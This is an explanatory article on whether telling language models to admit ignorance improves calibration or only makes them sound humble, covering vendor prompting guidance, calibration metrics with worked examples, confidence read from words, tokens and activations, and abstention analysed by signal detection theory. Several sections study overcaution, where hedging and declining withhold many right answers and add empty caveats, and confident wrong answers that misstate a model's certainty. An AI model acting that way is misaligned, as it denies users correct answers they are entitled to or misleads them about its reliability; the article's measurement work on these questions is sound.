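# Does telling a language model to admit ignorance improve its calibration, or only make it sound humble?

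## What the question asks, and how calibration is measured

A large language model is a program that learns from a large amount of text to produce more text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are built on such models. They answer many questions correctly, but their wrong answers usually sound as fluent and assured as their right ones, a habit that many tests encourage by giving no credit for "I don't know". Researchers call these confident wrong answers hallucinations. One simple remedy is to add a line to the prompt, the text that a user or developer gives the model before it answers, telling it to admit ignorance or to hedge when it is unsure. (A hedge, such as "probably" or "I think", weakens a claim while still making it.) This requires no retraining and may well make the model sound more careful at once, but whether its confidence then tracks its accuracy any better has to be measured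 separately.

The companies that build language models recommend telling them to admit ignorance. Anthropic's *Reduce hallucinations*, a guide for people who build products on its model Claude, lists explicit permission to admit uncertainty first among its basic techniques. In the sample prompt, Claude advises on a company takeover and is told to say "I don't have enough information to confidently assess this" wherever it is unsure or the report it was given lacks the necessary facts. Anthropic writes that this technique "can drastically reduce false information".

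OpenAI's *GPT-5.2 Prompting Guide* (2025) offers a longer block of text to prevent overconfident answers to questions that are ambiguous or need recent data. The text tells the model not to invent exact figures, line numbers or references when uncertain, and to prefer phrases like "Based on the provided context" to absolute claims. For legal, financial and other high-risk subjects, OpenAI suggests that the model also reread its draft for unstated assumptions, unsupported numbers and words like "always" or "guaranteed", and soften what it finds. The ban on invented figures concerns the substance of an answer, but some of the advice concerns only wording, and a model could delete every "guaranteed" without getting any better at telling its sound claims from its unsound ones. Neither company quantifies the benefit. OpenAI says in general terms that the advice in its guide comes from internal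 testing and customer feedback.

For a fuller account of what a developer wants from a hedge, one can turn to OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document on how the company's models should behave. It describes a goal and not a finding: in OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* the company presents it as a formal framework for the behaviour it wants. Under the version of October 2025, a model should express uncertainty whenever doing so would, or should, influence what the user does, and more explicitly when a mistake would be costly. "I don't know" is for cases where the model has no leading guess. "I think" or "It might be" is for a guess with a decent chance of being wrong. Percentages are for users and developers who ask for them. OpenAI also ranks the possible outcomes, from best to worst:

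1. a confident right answer
2. a hedged right answer
3. no answer
4. a hedged wrong answer
5. a confident wrong answer

(The company revised the document in August 2026 and added a section titled "Be clear about capabilities and limits", according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*.)

Under that ranking, a hedge improves the response when the underlying answer is wrong and makes it worse when the answer is right. Developers have noticed the second effect. In March 2026 OpenAI announced an update to GPT-5.3 Instant that cut "unnecessary dead ends, caveats" and similar clutter. A sample prompt in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* includes the instruction to "name uncertainty without becoming evasive". The sample prompts in OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2*, for a newer family of models, include no general instruction to admit ignorance. For long tasks, they contain instructions to make reasonable assumptions,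 state them and not second-guess them, but this advice is about finishing work and has little to do with factual questions. A developer who wants both fewer false claims and fewer empty caveats still needs a model that hedges when its answer is likely to be wrong.

### Four things an instruction might change

Suppose a developer adds one of these lines, and the model's answers then often include "I'm not certain". Four things may have changed, and any of them can change without the others.

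The simplest measure is how often the model hedges or abstains (declines to answer). This rate is easy to count, but it is also easy to raise. Even a program that replaced a random tenth of the model's answers with "I don't know" would raise it.

Targeting is about which answers the model holds back on. The *Model Spec* gives two examples in which a user asks for the MD5 hash of a word, a 32-character string that a standard procedure computes from any text. The hash of "hello" is all over the web, and OpenAI wants the model simply to give it. Adding "If I remember correctly" to the right hash counts as a minor fault. The model has not memorised the hash of "gremlin", so the good response is "I'm not sure", with a pointer to a tool that computes hashes. Giving a wrong hash is a violation, and adding "I believe" makes it less serious but still a violation. The two questions have the same form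 but call for opposite behaviour, so a blanket rule about hashes or modesty gets one of them wrong.

Another measure is how well the model's words match its own uncertainty, which can be observed by asking the same question many times and seeing how much the answers disagree. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, want "I am confident" to mean that the model would probably give the same answer if asked again, and "I am uncertain" to mean that it might well give a conflicting one. Researchers call this match faithfulness. A model can be faithful and still be wrong, for example if it says it is confident and gives the same false date twenty times running. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, compared 24 ways of estimating uncertainty from a model's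 outputs alone. They warn that the confidence a model reports may reflect a learned style of communication instead of what it has grounds to believe, and that it can shift with the wording of the prompt and the style of the instruction. This is a concern here because an instruction to admit ignorance is itself prompt wording that bears directly on style.

Finally, an instruction may change what readers believe. A perfectly placed "I think" achieves nothing if readers skim past it, and it does harm if it leads them to reject a correct answer. The *Model Spec*'s rule of thumb is to express uncertainty where it would or should influence the user's behaviour, so measuring the model's output alone can't settle whether an instruction satisfies it.

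### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration has a precise meaning in this field. A model is calibrated if, among all the answers to which it gives 70% confidence, 70% are right, and likewise at every other level. Wang and Zhang write the condition as

p(answer is right | confidence = q) = q

where the bar means "given that". The confidence may be a number the model states, or a number that researchers derive from its wording or its internal workings. The definition is the same for all of them.

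The usual summary figure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. To compute it, researchers sort the answers into groups of similar confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

ECE = Σₖ (nₖ / N) · |aₖ − cₖ|

Here N is the number of answers, and group k holds nₖ of them, with accuracy aₖ and average confidence cₖ. Zero is the best possible score. The score depends somewhat on the choice of groups, because errors inside a group can cancel. For example, if half the answers in a wide group have 90% confidence and half have 50%, and 70% of each half are right, the group shows no gap between average confidence and accuracy.

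Calibration concerns the level of confidence. Discrimination is the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones by their confidence, whatever the level. The formal version in Wang and Zhang is a condition on order: one answer should carry at least as much confidence as another exactly when it is at least as likely to be right. The common measure is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, a name from radar engineering that matters little here). Take every possible pair of one right answer and one wrong answer, and count how often the right one has the higher confidence. Ties count as half:

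AUROC = P(c⁺ > c⁻) + ½ · P(c⁺ = c⁻)

where c⁺ is the confidence of a randomly drawn right answer and c⁻ that of a randomly drawn wrong one. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 is what coin-flipping would give. Because only order matters, halving every confidence a model gives leaves its AUROC exactly where it was.

A third measure, the Brier score, combines both qualities. It comes from weather forecasting, where the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed it in 1950. Score each answer y = 1 if it is right and y = 0 if it is wrong, and average the squared distance from the confidence c:

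Brier = (1/N) · Σᵢ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

Lower is better. If all the answers in a group share the same confidence, the score splits exactly into three parts:

Brier = Σₖ (nₖ / N)(cₖ − aₖ)² − Σₖ (nₖ / N)(aₖ − a)² + a(1 − a)

with a standing for the model's overall accuracy. The first term is reliability, and despite its name it is an error, the squared counterpart of ECE. Resolution, which comes off the total, is large when the confidence levels divide the answers into groups with very different accuracy. The last term goes by the name of uncertainty. It depends only on how many answers are right, so no change in the model's stated confidence can touch it.

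### A model that gets 60 of 100 questions right

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, gets 60 right, and at first gives 95% confidence for every answer. Its ECE is 0.35, the gap between 95% and 60%. Its Brier score is 0.3625, the average of 0.05² for each of the 60 right answers and 0.95² for each of the 40 wrong ones. Its AUROC is 0.5 because every answer has the same confidence.

Now the developer tells the model to be humble, and it attaches 60% to every answer. The ECE drops to zero, so the model is perfectly calibrated by the formal definition, and the Brier score falls by a third, to 0.24. A paper that reported only those two figures could fairly claim a large success. But the AUROC stays at 0.5, so a reader still can't tell whether any given answer is one of the 60 correct ones or the 40 wrong ones. Yona and colleagues use the same case, a fixed 0.6 on every answer, to show that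 calibration does not imply discrimination. They also point out that a model that hedges in words equally on every answer gives no signal about which answers are right.

Another model sorts its answers into two confidence levels. It gives 60 answers a confidence of 80%, and 48 of them are right. It gives the other 40 a confidence of 30%, and 12 of them are right. The ECE is again zero, but the Brier score is now 0.18. The AUROC is based on pairs of one right and one wrong answer, of which there are 60 × 40 = 2,400. The right answer has the higher confidence in 1,344 pairs, and another 912 are ties, which count half, so the AUROC is (1,344 + 456) / 2,400 = 0.75.

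Another model could sort equally well but be overconfident, giving the same two groups 95% and 80% instead of 80% and 30%.

| Confidence attached to the 100 answers | ECE | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% on all | 0.35 | 0.1225 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.3625 | 0.5 |
| 60% on all | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| 80% on 60, 30% on 40 | 0 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.75 |
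| 95% on 60, 80% on 40 | 0.29 | 0.1135 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.2935 | 0.75 |

The boastful sorter has a much worse ECE than the uniformly humble model and a worse Brier score, but it is more useful for many purposes. Someone who checks a sample of its answers will learn that it is right 80% of the time when it gives 95%, and 30% of the time when it gives 80%, and can correct its later estimates. The humble model gives 60% to every answer, so no such correction can show which of its answers are more likely to be right.

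An instruction to admit ignorance can also lower confidence too far. For a model that attaches the same confidence c to all 100 answers, the Brier score is (c − 0.6)² + 0.24, which is lowest when c equals the model's accuracy of 60%. If confidence falls to 30%, the model is underconfident and its ECE is 0.30, nearly as bad as where it started. Lowering confidence across the board therefore helps only a model that was overconfident, and only up to a point. The same instruction could improve a weak model's scores and worsen a strong model's.

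### Declining to answer

Many instructions tell the model to say "I don't know" rather than give a numerical confidence. Judging the effect then requires both coverage (the share of questions the model answers) and accuracy on those questions.

If the sorting model declines the 40 questions on which it had 30% confidence, coverage falls to 60%. It gets 48 of the remaining 60 right, so accuracy on the questions it answers rises from 60% to 80%. The number of false answers drops from 40 to 12, but the model also withholds 12 right answers.

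A model that declines 40 questions at random will also have a coverage of 60%. On average it gives 36 right answers and 24 wrong ones. Its accuracy on the questions it answers is unchanged, and it has lost 24 right answers. But its false answers have fallen by two fifths, from 40 to 24, which might pass for a drastic reduction in false information. A count of errors is therefore a poor test of an instruction like Anthropic's, because declining questions reduces errors even when the choice of questions has nothing to do with what the model knows.

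How many correct answers a model must withhold to reduce its errors depends on its discrimination. Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model that gets 25% of its answers wrong and has an AUROC of 0.71. To bring the error rate down to 5% by abstaining, it had to discard 52% of its correct answers. With an AUROC of 0.85 it still lost about 28%, and the loss fell below 5% only at 0.95 or above. In published results on realistic factual questions, they found most AUROC values between 0.70 and 0.85. The exact percentages are specific to the simulation, since two models with the same AUROC can lose different shares of their correct answers for the same reduction in errors. But it seems safe to conclude that even a well-calibrated model, with discrimination at the level researchers commonly report, would have to withhold many correct answers to make its errors rare.

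### What counts as an improvement

"The instruction improved calibration" can therefore mean two things, one much more useful than the other. In the weak sense, it means that average confidence moved closer to average accuracy, as when the 95% model became the 60% model. This helps a person who would act on a 95% answer but not on a 60% one. However, a printed notice beside the chat window reading "right about 60% of the time" would help just as much, and it wouldn't show which answers were wrong.

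An instruction to admit ignorance helps in the strong sense only if it improves discrimination, so that the model's confidence better separates right answers from wrong ones, or targeting, so that its hedges and refusals fall more accurately on wrong answers. A lower Brier score is evidence of such an improvement only if the resolution term has grown, and a lower ECE is not evidence of it at all. When the model abstains, evaluators need to examine accuracy and coverage together and ask whether it has become better at distinguishing questions it would get right from those it would get wrong, or has only raised its threshold for answering. Signal detection theory calls the first a change in sensitivity and the second a change in criterion.

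## Confidence read from words, token probabilities and internal activations

To test whether an instruction improves a model's calibration or only makes it sound humble, an evaluator needs a confidence score for each answer. The model can state one if the prompt asks for it. Researchers can also compute a score from the probabilities of the answer's tokens, from how often the model repeats the answer when asked again, or from its internal activations. These scores often differ for the same answer. Some also shift with the wording of the prompt, which makes it harder to test the effect of a prompt change.

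### How to compute each score

The simplest method is to ask the model how confident it is. In 2023, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues wrote a prompt, since reused by other researchers, that tells the model to give its best guess and then a number between 0 and 1 for how likely that guess is to be right. This number is the stated confidence. Wang and Zhang describe two refinements. The model can reason before giving its number, or it can list several candidate answers with a probability for each, sometimes including "None of the above", so that it has to divide its confidence among them.

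A phrase such as "I'm fairly sure" takes more work to score because researchers have to decide what number it stands for. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, showed answers containing such phrases to native speakers of seven languages. For each answer, the speakers gave the lowest and highest chance of being right that the AI seemed to assign to it. The researchers fitted a probability distribution to these ranges and scored new phrases by their similarity to the rated ones. For English phrases, the lowest and highest figures were 23 percentage points apart on average, so a score based on hedges is imprecise even if the hedges accurately reflect the model's confidence.

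Token confidence needs no request. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and before it writes each one it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. For an answer with tokens y₁ to y_T after a prompt x, the usual score is the geometric mean of their probabilities:

token confidence = [p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)]^(1/T)

If an answer's three tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.6, their product is 0.27, and the confidence score is its cube root, about 0.65. Taking the root keeps long answers from scoring low just because they are long. For a multiple-choice question, researchers can take the probabilities of the letters A to D, divide each by their sum, and use the largest result as the confidence score.

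The formula for this score includes the prompt x, so the same answer can score differently after a different prompt. The score also applies to a specific string of words rather than to the claim they express, so a model that could phrase a fact in five ways may give each phrasing a modest probability even if it would never give a different answer.

P(True) is the probability a model assigns to the token "True" when researchers show it a question with a proposed answer and ask whether the answer is true. It is still a token probability, but it reflects the model's confidence in the claim more directly than the probability of the answer's own tokens, which also depends on wording.

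Agreement among repeated samples requires no access to probabilities at all. The researcher asks the same question N times, with some randomness in the model's choice of tokens, and takes the share of the most common answer:

agreement = maxₖ nₖ / N

where nₖ is the number of times answer k came up. Terranova and colleagues used ten samples. With free text, someone first has to settle which answers mean the same thing, and Wang and Zhang describe methods that leave this to a separate model, which checks whether one answer implies another. The disagreement that remains is the model's intrinsic uncertainty, the standard for judging faithfulness.

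Finally, researchers can look inside. As a model processes text, each of its layers turns every token into a long list of numbers, called activations. A linear probe is a small classifier that takes one such list, h, forms a weighted sum, and squeezes the result into a probability:

p(answer is right) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

The weights w and the constant b come from training on answers that researchers have already marked right or wrong. The training penalty is −log p for a right answer and −log(1 − p) for a wrong one, so confident mistakes receive the largest penalties. *LUMOS* (2026) reads the activations at the last token of a question and its answer, trains one probe per layer, and keeps the layer whose probe best separates right answers from wrong ones on a separate set of questions. The language model does not change. But a probe needs marked answers for training, which the other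 methods do not, and this gives it an advantage that is easy to overlook in a comparison.

### A disagreement over which score is best

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), an early and influential paper, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic argued that models can judge their own answers. They had models propose answers, then computed P(True), the probability a model assigns to its answer being true. According to the summary in *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026), confidence was higher for right answers, but the self-assessment was imperfect.

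Later papers disagreed about how best to measure a model's confidence. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) reviewed the comparisons. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian et al., 2023) found that models' stated confidence scores were better calibrated than their conditional probabilities. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong et al., 2024) found that agreement among sampled answers worked better than stated confidence. Ni et al. (2024) favoured token confidence for less common questions.

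Some of this conflict arises because papers use "probability" for different measurements. Tian and colleagues had no access to the token probabilities of the models they tested, so they drew ten samples per question and used the frequency of each answer. Their "conditional probability" is therefore close to what Xiong and colleagues called agreement, and the two papers reached opposite conclusions from nearly the same comparison. However, Xiong and colleagues drew their samples from a prompt that also asked for confidence, while Tian and colleagues seem to have used the question alone. Kim and Kang found the same split among 15 methods from 12 studies, of which nine took the probability from a prompt that does not ask for confidence and six from a prompt that does.

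In a larger benchmark of 24 methods on four models, Wang and Zhang also found that no single method was best everywhere, though methods that combine several signals did well under most conditions.

### The same answers after different prompts

Kim and Kang measured how much the choice of prompt matters. They tested five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters (one Llama, two from Mistral and two Qwen models) on four sets of factual questions, for 20 combinations with 734 to 1,155 questions each. Every model answered each question once, using the 2023 prompt from Tian and colleagues, and stated a probability along with its answer. Kim and Kang then kept the answer, the stated probability and the mark for correctness fixed, and changed only the text in front of the answer when they computed its token confidence. In one condition this text was the bare question followed by "Answer:". In another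 it was the full prompt that had produced the answer, with "Guess:" at the start of the reply.

Token confidence had an average AUROC of 0.568 after the bare question, not much better than chance, and 0.757 after the full prompt. The AUROC rose in all 20 combinations. The stated numbers were the same in both cases, so their average AUROC stayed at 0.702. On average, then, stated confidence discriminated better than token confidence after the bare question but worse after the full prompt, even though the answers were the same. The ranking of the two measures reversed by a statistically clear margin in 8 of the 20 combinations, and less clearly in another 5.

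The average ECE gave almost no hint of the change. It was 0.309 after the bare question and 0.308 after the full prompt, while the average token confidence had gone from 15% to 73%. It was below accuracy in 18 of the 20 combinations before, and above accuracy in all 20 afterwards. Two errors of similar size in opposite directions had produced the same figure. (In individual combinations ECE moved a good deal, and there too the better score flipped in 8 of 20.)

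One might guess that asking for a probability makes the model's token probabilities more informative. Kim and Kang tested this by building up the prompt in steps:

| Text in front of the same answers | Token AUROC |
|---|---|
| Question alone, reply begins "Answer:" | 0.549 |
| Question alone, reply begins "Guess:" | 0.611 |
| Instruction to give only a short guess | 0.719 |
| Full prompt without the request for a probability | 0.759 |
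| Full prompt | 0.757 |

Asking for a probability did not improve discrimination, although it raised average token confidence from 66% to 73%. Telling the model to answer briefly produced the largest gain. The size of each edit's effect depends on the order of the edits, but in the other order that Kim and Kang tried, asking for a probability lowered AUROC slightly.

A likely explanation is the format of the answer. A chat model that receives a bare question will often begin with a sentence such as "The capital of Australia is", so "Canberra" gets a low probability as the first word, no matter how well established the fact is. An instruction to answer briefly removes much of this noise. Two of Kim and Kang's checks fit this explanation. When multiple-choice prompts already asked for only a letter, the average shift in AUROC was only 0.043 and no flips occurred. In base models, which have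 not been trained for conversation, AUROC rose in just 9 of 20 combinations. Larger chat models, up to 72 billion parameters, still showed the full effect.

An instruction can therefore change the measurement of confidence as well as the model's behavior. Suppose a developer adds a paragraph that tells the model to answer concisely and to say so when it is unsure, and token AUROC rises from 0.57 to 0.75. Comparing token confidence before and after the change can't establish that the model's self-knowledge improved, because Kim and Kang obtained a rise of that size without changing a single answer. None of their prompts told the model to admit ignorance, so their experiment does not show how much that instruction alone would change the score.

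The same problem affects systems that withhold an answer when token confidence falls below a cutoff. Kim and Kang fitted a correction that turns token confidence into a calibrated probability under one prompt, then applied it under the other. Corrections fitted under the right prompt gave Brier scores of 0.17 to 0.20. Using the other prompt's correction worsened the score by 0.05 to 0.15 on average, depending on the method and the direction of the switch. A developer who edits the instruction but keeps the old cutoff may see the rate of withheld answers jump for this reason alone.

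### Multiple-choice questions in seven languages

Terranova and colleagues compared four of the scores on 23 open models, using 1,000 multiple-choice questions in each of the seven languages. Option probabilities were the best calibrated, followed by agreement among samples and then by hedges, which the researchers converted to numbers using the native speakers' ratings. Stated percentages were the worst. Models tended to give round values such as 25%, 50% and 75%, and sometimes expressed less than 25% confidence in an answer they had chosen from four options, even though random guessing would be right 25% of the time. Calibration was better in English than in the other languages, though the difference from French was not significant.

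The study also tested something close to an instruction to hedge. With a plain prompt, the option probabilities had an average ECE of 0.11. When the prompt asked for a verbal expression of confidence along with the letter, and gave five examples, the ECE of the same kind of score rose to 0.28. Format is a less convincing explanation here, because dividing by the total for the four letters already discounts any tendency to start the answer with something else. But the five examples and changes in the answers themselves may explain part of the rise. This is a second case in which a score that researchers treat as internal changed with the request, though it doesn't establish that asking for hedges damages a model's underlying calibration.

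The ranking reversed when Terranova and colleagues removed the answer options and let a smaller group of models write freely. Hedges had an ECE of 0.490, and average token probability had 0.537. They attribute this to token probability measuring the fluency of the text more than confidence in it. Both scores are poor, since the model in the earlier example had a lower ECE, 0.35, despite giving 95% to every answer.

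### The scale for stated numbers

Stated confidence has its own measurement problems. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models to rate their confidence on the usual scale from 0 to 100 and found that the three most common numbers made up between 78% and 92% of each model's reports. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100 for 68% of its answers, and 79% of those answers were right. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports similar behavior in three smaller reasoning models. Fewer than 5% of their sampled responses had a confidence below 50%, and confidence clustered at the top of the scale for wrong answers as it did for right ones.

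A scale from 0 to 20 worked better. Dai and Wang measured this by metacognitive efficiency, a ratio from signal detection theory that is 1 when confidence reports capture all the available information about which answers are right, and 0 when they capture none. It rose from 0.92 to 0.95 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.82 to 0.89 for LLaMA-4-Maverick. Efficiency fell when the scale ran from 60 (no confidence) to 100 (certainty). The models still clustered near 100, and GPT-5.2's efficiency dropped to 0.69. On an unusual scale from 3 to 38, one Qwen model gave numbers well outside the range 21% of the time.

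These figures call for some caution because Dai and Wang report that GPT-5.2 solved only 78% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics questions, which looks low for such a strong model. The clustering is so large that it would still be there if the figures were well off, but the differences between scales are small and might not be.

Asking GPT-5.2 to play a well-calibrated forecaster made a negligible difference to its efficiency. ECE also becomes unstable when so few distinct numbers are in use. On one question set, GPT-5.2's ECE was 0.082 when Dai and Wang cut the scale into groups of equal width, and 0.051 when they made groups with equal numbers of answers. If a paper reported that an instruction improved ECE by 0.03, the grouping could account for the whole improvement.

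Kim and Kang found another weakness when they supplied an answer after "Guess:" and let the model write only the probability. The model gave correct answers only 5.6 percentage points more confidence than plausible wrong answers from another model. On trivia questions, it gave the standard form of a correct answer 11 points more than another accepted form, so the form of an answer affected confidence about twice as much as whether it was correct. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) examines how a model arrives at these numbers internally.

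### What a probe adds to the model's own number

*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that, in models of 3 to 9 billion parameters, probes of internal activations reached an AUROC between 0.6 and 0.8 on questions where stated confidence was near chance. This suggests that small models' activations hold information about correctness that their stated confidence doesn't reflect. If so, a good instruction might get the models to use some of that information when they state their confidence.

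In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) tested Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a model trained to predict news events, on 302 questions with ten forecasts each. The standard prompt explains the Brier score and tells the model to maximise its reward under it, but the model was still overconfident at the upper end of the scale. When it stated 93% it was right 70% of the time, and when it stated 75% it was right 44% of the time.

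Their main probe is more elaborate than a linear one. It first condenses the activations from the whole text into a small table of how they vary together, then applies the logistic formula to that table. The probe had an ECE of 0.044, against 0.093 for the stated confidence, so its probabilities were closer to how often the forecasts came true. But the two were about equally good at separating forecasts that would come true from those that would not, with AUROCs of 0.756 and 0.758.

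The probe learned from thousands of forecasts with known outcomes, while the model's confidence was compared as stated. Anyone with the same outcomes could correct the stated confidence, lowering 93% to 70% and 75% to 44%, and remove much of its error without looking inside the model. In a mathematics experiment by Sarfati and colleagues, which used a model trained to state calibrated confidence, the corrected stated numbers had a slightly lower ECE than the probe, 0.125 against 0.143.

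The probe discriminated better in that experiment, with an AUROC of 0.929 against 0.865 for token confidence, the best alternative. It also beat stated confidence in forecasts by GLM-4.5-Air, with an AUROC of 0.783 against 0.691, and kept a clear advantage after the researchers removed cases in which the model had already written a probability in its reasoning. For the related GLM-4.7-Flash, the advantage left after a similar check was too small to distinguish from chance. Some models' activations therefore seem to contain information about their errors that their stated confidence leaves out, but the forecaster in the paper's main example mostly needed its numbers lowered.

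### Where probes fail to carry over

A probe may learn an internal sign that the model's answer is correct, or it may only learn which topics in its training set the model tends to get wrong. Either kind of probe could do well on new questions from the same set, so researchers test probes on different sets.

Probes transfer unevenly to new sets of questions. Jafar, Ghani and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Pre-Generation Answer Error Probes Transfer?*, trained probes on a small Gemma model to predict its errors before it began to answer. On unfamiliar sets of the same type, AUROC fell moderately, from 0.759 to 0.709 for questions whose answers appear in a supplied passage and from 0.624 to 0.558 for medical questions. Probes trained on one of these tasks and tested on the other performed at chance. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), probes trained only on TruthfulQA, a set of questions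 that invite common misconceptions, scored between 0.39 and 0.66 on three other sets. A score below 0.5 means the probe tended to rank wrong answers above right ones.

Other probes carry over better. *No Answer Needed* (2025) trained a probe on trivia questions, using only the activations for the question. Except on GSM8K, it kept more of its accuracy on other datasets than classifiers that saw only the question's text. How well a probe carries over also depends on the model. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) measured how far probes beat a baseline that always predicts the more common outcome. On datasets not used in training, the probe for a Llama model kept 81% of that margin, while the probes for a Gemma and a Qwen model lost all of theirs.

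Training a probe on several datasets at once often helps. In *The Confidence Manifold*, it raised scores on unfamiliar datasets by more than 20 percentage points for several chat models, but by very little for the older GPT-2 family. Simplifying a probe can hurt its performance in ways that ordinary tests miss. When *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) limited the number of dimensions a probe could use, performance collapsed on PopQA but held up much better on familiar trivia. PopQA has many questions about obscure subjects, where an admission of ignorance would be most useful.

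### What each score can show about an instruction

Stated confidence is the natural place to start, because users see it. If a model gives the same answers with and without the instruction, but its stated confidence has a higher AUROC with it, then the instruction has helped users tell right answers from wrong ones. Both conditions must use the same confidence scale and the same wording of the request. The comparison can't show whether the instruction changed the model's uncertainty or only how the model reports it. If the answers also change, a higher AUROC may only mean that the new mistakes are easier to spot.

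To test token confidence, an evaluator can follow Kim and Kang's design and measure the token probabilities of a fixed set of answers with and without the instruction in the prompt. The answers and their grades are the same in both cases, so any difference is a change in the measurement. The evaluator can also use token confidence from the original prompt as a fixed reference, to check whether the questions the model declines when given the instruction are those on which its confidence was low without it.

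P(True) makes it easier to measure confidence the same way with and without the instruction, because the question about truth comes in a separate prompt. The evaluator can include the instruction when collecting answers and leave it out when asking whether they are true. If the instruction is in both prompts, a fall in P(True) might mean only that the instruction made the model less likely to write "True" about any answer.

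If an instruction leads a model to say "I don't know" ten times out of ten, the agreement formula gives a perfect score of 1 even though the model never answered the question. Evaluators therefore have to count abstentions separately, or measure agreement without the instruction and use that as the reference. Even then, they can't use agreement to detect a false belief that the model repeats every time.

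A probe can indicate how much an instruction could improve a model's stated confidence. If the probe separates right from wrong answers much better than the stated confidence does, as with GLM-4.5-Air, the model's activations contain information that better reporting might convey. There is less reason to expect a new line in the prompt to help readers pick out wrong answers when the two perform equally well, as with the forecaster. However, activations depend on the whole prompt, so a probe trained without the instruction may give misleading scores once it is added. The evaluator has to retest the probe on graded answers from the new prompt before interpreting any change.

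## Admitting ignorance more often, and admitting it on the right questions

The most visible effect of telling a model to admit ignorance is that it declines more questions. In *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, answered 97% of a large set of factual questions. When the prompt gave it permission to say "I don't know", it answered 29%, and the share of its answers that were wrong fell from 53% to 22%. The model may have become better at identifying the questions it would get wrong, or only more willing to decline.

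### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory separates admitting ignorance more often from admitting it on the right questions. In this theory, each question gives the model some amount of evidence that its answer would be wrong, and the model abstains when that evidence passes a threshold. Questions the model would get wrong tend to produce more of this evidence than those it would get right, but the two ranges overlap, so no threshold separates them perfectly. Sensitivity is the distance between the ranges, and the criterion is the position of the threshold.

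An evaluator needs two rates to estimate them. The hit rate, H, is how often the model abstains on questions it would get wrong. The false-alarm rate, FA, is how often it abstains on questions it would get right. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ · [z(H) + z(FA)]

where d′ is sensitivity and c is the criterion. The function z converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve, so that z(0.5) = 0, z(0.84) ≈ 1 and z(0.16) ≈ −1. A d′ of zero means that the model abstains equally often on both kinds of question. A high c means that it rarely abstains, and a negative c that it abstains readily.

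Suppose a model abstains on 84% of the questions it would get wrong and on 16% of those it would get right. Its d′ is 2 and its c is 0. A developer then tells it to be careful, and the two rates rise to 98% and 50%. Only 2% of the potential errors now reach the user, down from 16%, but the model also withholds half of its right answers. Its d′ is still about 2, while its c has fallen to about −1.

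Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, apply the same formulas to the related decision of whether a model should act at all, for example by calling an outside tool. On one test, two small models had almost the same balanced accuracy, 0.65 and 0.64. One rarely called the tool when it should have, while the other called it on most examples, including many where it should not have. The models distinguished cases that needed the tool from those that didn't about equally well, but they needed opposite corrections, which balanced accuracy does not show.

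Dong and colleagues also moved the criterion on purpose. They trained four models to imitate copies of themselves whose activations they had nudged towards acting. The criterion shifted in that direction in all four, with no significant change in sensitivity, although the data for two of them were too imprecise to rule out a modest change. Accuracy rose where a model had been too reluctant to act, and mostly fell or stayed level where it had been too ready. None of their prompts told a model to admit ignorance, but the experiment shows that a model's willingness to act can change a good deal while its ability to judge when to act stays about the same.

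### Permission to say "I don't know"

To compute H and FA, an evaluator has to know how the model would have answered the questions it declined. Zong and colleagues let the model either answer or say "I don't know", but it has to follow each "I don't know" with a best guess in the same reply. They grade that guess like any other answer. Their main test is PopQA, with 14,267 questions.

The plain prompt adds very little to the question beyond the line "If you truly don't know, first say 'I don't know'", followed by a request for a best guess. Given the question alone, GPT-5 mini gave 45 right answers and 52 wrong ones out of every 100 questions. With the plain prompt, it gave 23 right answers and 6 wrong ones and declined the other 71. Its abstentions were far from random, since declining 71 questions at random would have left about 14 right answers and 15 wrong ones.

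But GPT-5 mini's few abstentions before the instruction weren't random either. On the bare question, it abstained on 5.0% of the questions it would get wrong and 0.6% of those it would get right. With the plain prompt, those rates rose to 87.7% and 53.2%. Zong and colleagues measure targeting as the first rate minus the second (H − FA, known as Youden's J). This difference rises from 0.044 to 0.345, which looks like a large improvement.

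The formulas for d′ and c give a different picture. This is a calculation from the published table and not a result in the paper:

| Prompt | z(H) | z(FA) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare question | −1.64 | −2.51 | 0.87 | 2.08 |
| Plain "I don't know" prompt | 1.16 | 0.08 | 1.08 | −0.62 |

Sensitivity (d′) rises by about 0.2, while the criterion (c) falls by 2.7 standard deviations. J rises steeply because it depends on the criterion as well as on sensitivity. A model that almost never abstains can't catch many errors, so its J is near zero even if it could reliably separate the questions it would get right from those it would get wrong. With d′ held at 1.08, moving c from 2.08 to −0.62 would raise J from 0.06 to 0.35.

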